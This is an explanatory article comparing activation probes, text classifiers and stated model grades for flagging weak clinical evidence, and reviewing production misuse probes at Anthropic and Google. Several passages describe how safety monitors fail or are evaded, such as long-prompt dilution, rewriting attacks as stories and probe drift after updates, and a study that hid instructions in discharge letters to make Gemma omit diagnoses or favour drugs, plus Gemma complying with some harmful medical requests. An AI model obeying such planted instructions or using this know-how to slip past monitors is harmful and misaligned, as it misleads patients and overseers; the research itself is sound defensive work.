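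5. Every month, reviewers grade a random sample that includes claims without a warning. If they checked only flagged claims, they would never find the weak ones that the probe missed.

Tayebi Arasteh's flag for weak claims, meaning those graded low or very low, had a median AUROC of 69.2%. Its median accuracy was 70.6%, lower than the 72.9% it would have scored by flagging every claim, since 2,255 of the 3,093 test claims were weak.

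The flag would also need calibrating before a doctor saw its probabilities. Its Brier scores (lower is better) were between 0.2 and 0.3 across the 22 probes. Giving every claim the same 72.9% chance of being weak would score 0.198 (0.729 × 0.271), about as good as the best probe.

Setting the threshold by how bad each kind of error is doesn't work well here either. By the earlier triage rule, a hospital that considers a missed weak claim four times as bad as a needless check should flag any claim with more than a 1 in 5 chance of being weak. When almost three quarters of claims are weak, the hospital would flag nearly all of them, and doctors would soon ignore the warnings.

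### What the flag adds when review time is short

The flag is more useful for deciding what to check first. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are weak, and *recall* is the share of weak claims that the flag catches. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall. The flag's median area was 83.9%, compared with 72.9% for flagging at random.

The table estimates how many weak claims reviewers would find if they checked only some of the 3,093 claims. The estimates assume that the scores of weak and stronger claims form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 69.2%. This implies a precision-recall area of about 85%, so the estimates may be slightly too high.

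| Claims checked | Weak claims found, random order | Weak claims found, highest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 219 | about 275 |
| 900 | 656 | about 785 |
| 1,500 | 1,094 | about 1,260 |

Reviewers with time to check 300 claims would find about a quarter more weak ones by using the flag. But about 135 of the 300 claims with the lowest scores would still be weak, so a doctor who took the lack of a warning as a sign of good evidence would often be wrong.

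These figures also depend on how common weak claims are. If a threshold flagged 30% of the test claims, about 87% of the flagged claims would be weak. In a collection where only 30% of claims are weak, that share would fall to about 52% at the same threshold, even if the probe ranked claims equally well. "Weak" here mostly means that a trial fell outside the top quarter of an automated risk-of-bias ranking, which isn't what a GRADE panel means by it.

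### Four ways to get a grade

| | Stated grade | Score distribution | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | None | None, or some for recalibration | Hundreds to thousands | Hundreds to thousands |
| Access | Any model | Token probabilities | Activations | Only the text |
| Extra cost per case | A short output | Almost none | Almost none if the model is already reading the text | Very low for word counts |
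| Moving to a new scale | Change the prompt | Change the prompt | Collect labels and retrain | Collect labels and retrain |
| Explanation | Written reasons, which may not be the real ones | How the model is split between grades | A number | The words that raised the score |

For clinical claims, the text classifier is the best of these so far. It ranked the four grades better than any probe, it works alongside any model, and a reviewer can see which words affected the score. A flag that takes little compute may still be useful, as Tayebi Arasteh argues, but that is no reason to build it from activations.

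A probe is worth using when it beats a text classifier trained on the same labels, on sources that neither has seen. This is most likely when the label concerns the model itself, such as whether its forecast will prove right or its verdict will change when two answers swap places, because the text alone doesn't show how the model processed it. But some of these probes also rely on features of the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether the model would answer correctly. On questions from before the model's training cutoff, predictions based on simple features of the prompt achieved most of the probe's improvement over always making the same prediction.

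A probe can also use less compute than a separate language model. If a model is already processing a long patient record, a probe can reuse its activations, whereas a separate language model would have to process the whole record again. The saving is small for a one-sentence claim.

### Access, new cases and model updates

Most methods that examine a model's internals need its weights, as Orgad and colleagues point out in their paper on actionable interpretability. A hospital that uses a closed model through an interface can't train a probe on it, but could run the same text through an open model and probe that. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* describes how the technology company Rakuten uses such a "sidecar" model to find personal information in text. The probe scored 96%, compared with 51% when the same model acted as a judge. These results come from Goodfire itself, which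 sells interpretability tools. A sidecar probe shows nothing about the model that wrote the answer, so it is a text classifier that takes its features from a language model.

Probes can also fail on new kinds of input. The clinical probes did no better than chance on a grading system absent from their training, and a long input can be enough to make a probe fail. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long prompts, many of them close to a million tokens. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a prompt that long, so it barely affects the average. A probe that took the highest score from any ten-token window missed only 3%. Patient records pose the same problem, because one line about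 chest pain can matter more than pages of routine notes.

Developers also keep changing their models, for example by compressing them or fine-tuning them on new data. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tests whether a probe still works after 12 kinds of update by running it, unchanged, on the updated model's activations. Checking AUROC alone isn't enough, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a threshold gives false alarms on 5% of harmless cases, and an update raises every score by half a standard deviation. AUROC stays the same, but false alarms rise to about 13% if the scores follow a bell curve.

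*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites advice to retrain probes after fine-tuning and recalibrate them after updates. In its own test of a change from the base to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold stayed within a factor of two. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference points, so that a probe depends less on one version of a model. Training a model against a fixed probe can shift the model's activations until the probe stops working, but retrained probes still found the signal in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).

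### Probes in production

The most detailed account of a production system comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system protects Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get dangerous help from a model, in this case with weapons of mass destruction. A linear probe scores each exchange while the model writes, using a running average so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange. The final score combines the two:

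$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the additional compute at about 1%. Probes require little arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion.

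In a test on past jailbreak attempts, a probe stopped attacks almost as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and their scores were less alike than those of two separate classifiers. This is a good reason to use a probe even when a text classifier is slightly better.

The evidence that the final system is safer is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper to run. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, the lowest rate in the study. They found five in 569,000 attempts on the previous version, which had no probe. At that rate, we would expect one or two in 198,000, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

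Kramár and colleagues had a similar aim at Google DeepMind, and their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. On the test data, their selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose activations the probe read, had an error of 2.04% when asked to classify the prompts. The model's stated verdicts were therefore at least as good as the probe's, the reverse of the gap in most of the studies of expert grades. However, the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

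Using both methods gave the best results. The researchers set two thresholds, accepted the probe's classification when its score was above the upper one or below the lower one, and sent the remaining cases to Gemini. With 8% of cases sent to Gemini, the combination had a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. All the methods remained vulnerable to disguised requests. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

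Much of the interest in probes comes from how little compute they need. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that OpenAI looks for signs of misalignment in every session where its Astra model uses tools, which takes significant compute. But the Anthropic and Google probes answer a yes-or-no question about misuse, and a stronger model checks the doubtful cases. Neither company has reported using a probe to grade anything on an expert scale.

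### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A hospital could also combine the model's stated estimate with a probe's. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) did this with an open model of 13 billion parameters. The model read radiologists' reports on spinal scans and stated the probability of three kinds of narrowing at six levels of the spine. A small neural network estimated the same probabilities from the model's last-layer activations. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned model (a higher F1 is better).

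| Source of the probability | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Probe | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Average of the two | 0.94 | 0.14 |

Averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's stated ones improved accuracy slightly but spoiled the probe's calibration, because half of each average came from the badly calibrated stated probabilities. Recalibrating those first might have avoided this. Averaging also helps only when both sources are informative. In Tayebi Arasteh's study, the stated grades had almost no relation to the labels, so averaging them with the probe's grades would mostly add noise.

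The system sends a case to a person when its probability $p$ is close to one half, measuring confidence as $2\,|p - 0.5|$. This suits a task where both kinds of error are equally bad, but it would suit triage less well. If a hospital refers anyone with more than a 1 in 11 chance of an emergency, a patient at 9% is almost exactly at the threshold, yet the formula gives a confidence of 0.82.

Strong and colleagues tried the system with 20 people who had biomedical backgrounds but weren't spinal specialists. Each person judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 cases. When they disagreed with the model, they saw its reasons for and against the diagnosis and could change their answer. All 20 were more accurate after this guidance, and on average they beat the model. There was no comparison group that was told only that the model disagreed, so it isn't clear how much the reasons helped. The guidance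 also couldn't correct errors that the person and the model shared.

Later systems have mostly sent uncertain cases to a larger model instead of a person. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic data to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. A blog post of the same title describes sending the cases closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaging the two predictions. This consistently did better than the probe or the language model alone. In a similar system, a clinician could review only the cases that remain doubtful after the larger model has assessed them.

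### Turning activations into text

A probe gives a number for one property, and a clinician can't question that number. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a *natural-language autoencoder*, in which one model describes an activation vector in words and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so it needs no expert labels.

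The researchers used it to look for manipulation. In 50 hospital discharge letters, they hid instructions that told Gemma 3 27B either to leave out diagnoses or to favour two particular drugs. Some instructions took the form of a style guide, and others imitated a system message. A separate model then looked for signs of manipulation in either the descriptions or Gemma's answer, without seeing the letter.

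| Hidden instruction | Form | Detected from descriptions | Detected from answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out diagnoses | Style guide | 98% | 4% |
| Leave out diagnoses | Imitation system message | 90% | 2% |
| Favour two drugs | Style guide | 78% | 24% |
| Favour two drugs | Imitation system message | 14% | 0% |

On unaltered letters, the false-alarm rate was at most 4% for either source. The descriptions did worst on the most effective drug attack, in which all 50 answers recommended one of the target drugs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the descriptions revealed nearly all the omissions, but their detection rate for that drug attack was no higher than their false-alarm rate.

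The comparison for omissions is uneven because the judge didn't see the letter, and without it a summary that leaves out a cancer diagnosis looks normal. Hauke and colleagues withheld the letter so that its hidden instruction couldn't mislead the judge too. That was sensible, but checking the summary against the letter's diagnoses might have caught many of the same omissions. The descriptions may also show only that Gemma had read an instruction, not that it had reached a judgement and withheld it.

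The descriptions aren't the model's own report either, because a second model writes them. The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions may reflect what the second model knows instead of what it reads from the activations. The low false-alarm rate makes it unlikely that the descriptions are entirely invented, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence is accurate. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it generates a description for every token of the answer.

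A second experiment used 20 harmful medical requests, of which Gemma refused 14 and complied with 6. Concern appeared in the descriptions of Gemma's activations, taken while it was still reading, for 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse and for none of 20 harmless ones. But the same concern appeared for the requests it complied with, so signs of danger in the activations didn't predict refusal. Nobody appears to have tested whether such descriptions can convey the strength of medical evidence. If they could, a reviewer would get reasons as well as a grade, and could check those reasons against the trials.

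### Can people act on internal readings?

Orgad and colleagues argue that estimates of uncertainty from a model's activations can help a user decide when to trust an answer, or help a system decide when to pass a question to another method. They think researchers have too rarely tested such uses. They want interpretability methods to be compared with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, and they want trials of whether people make better decisions with the results.

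Much of the same evidence also supports the sceptical case. Orgad and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning often steer models better than interpretability methods do, and that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance. They accept that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of an advantage over simpler methods. The triage researchers failed to correct missed hazards, which suggests that a reading may identify an error without helping anyone fix the model.

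An alarm can be useful without fixing the model, as long as it brings the right cases to someone who can deal with them. Probes in production systems can do this for misuse with little compute. For expert grades, the sceptics currently have the better case, because the clinical flag loses its main advantage once a text classifier is available.

Tayebi Arasteh leaves the effect on real reviews to future studies with clinicians. One such study could give doctors the same evidence summaries with a probe's warnings, a text classifier's warnings, the model's stated grades or no grades. Researchers would compare how many weakly supported claims the doctors caught, how many sound ones they rejected and how long they took.
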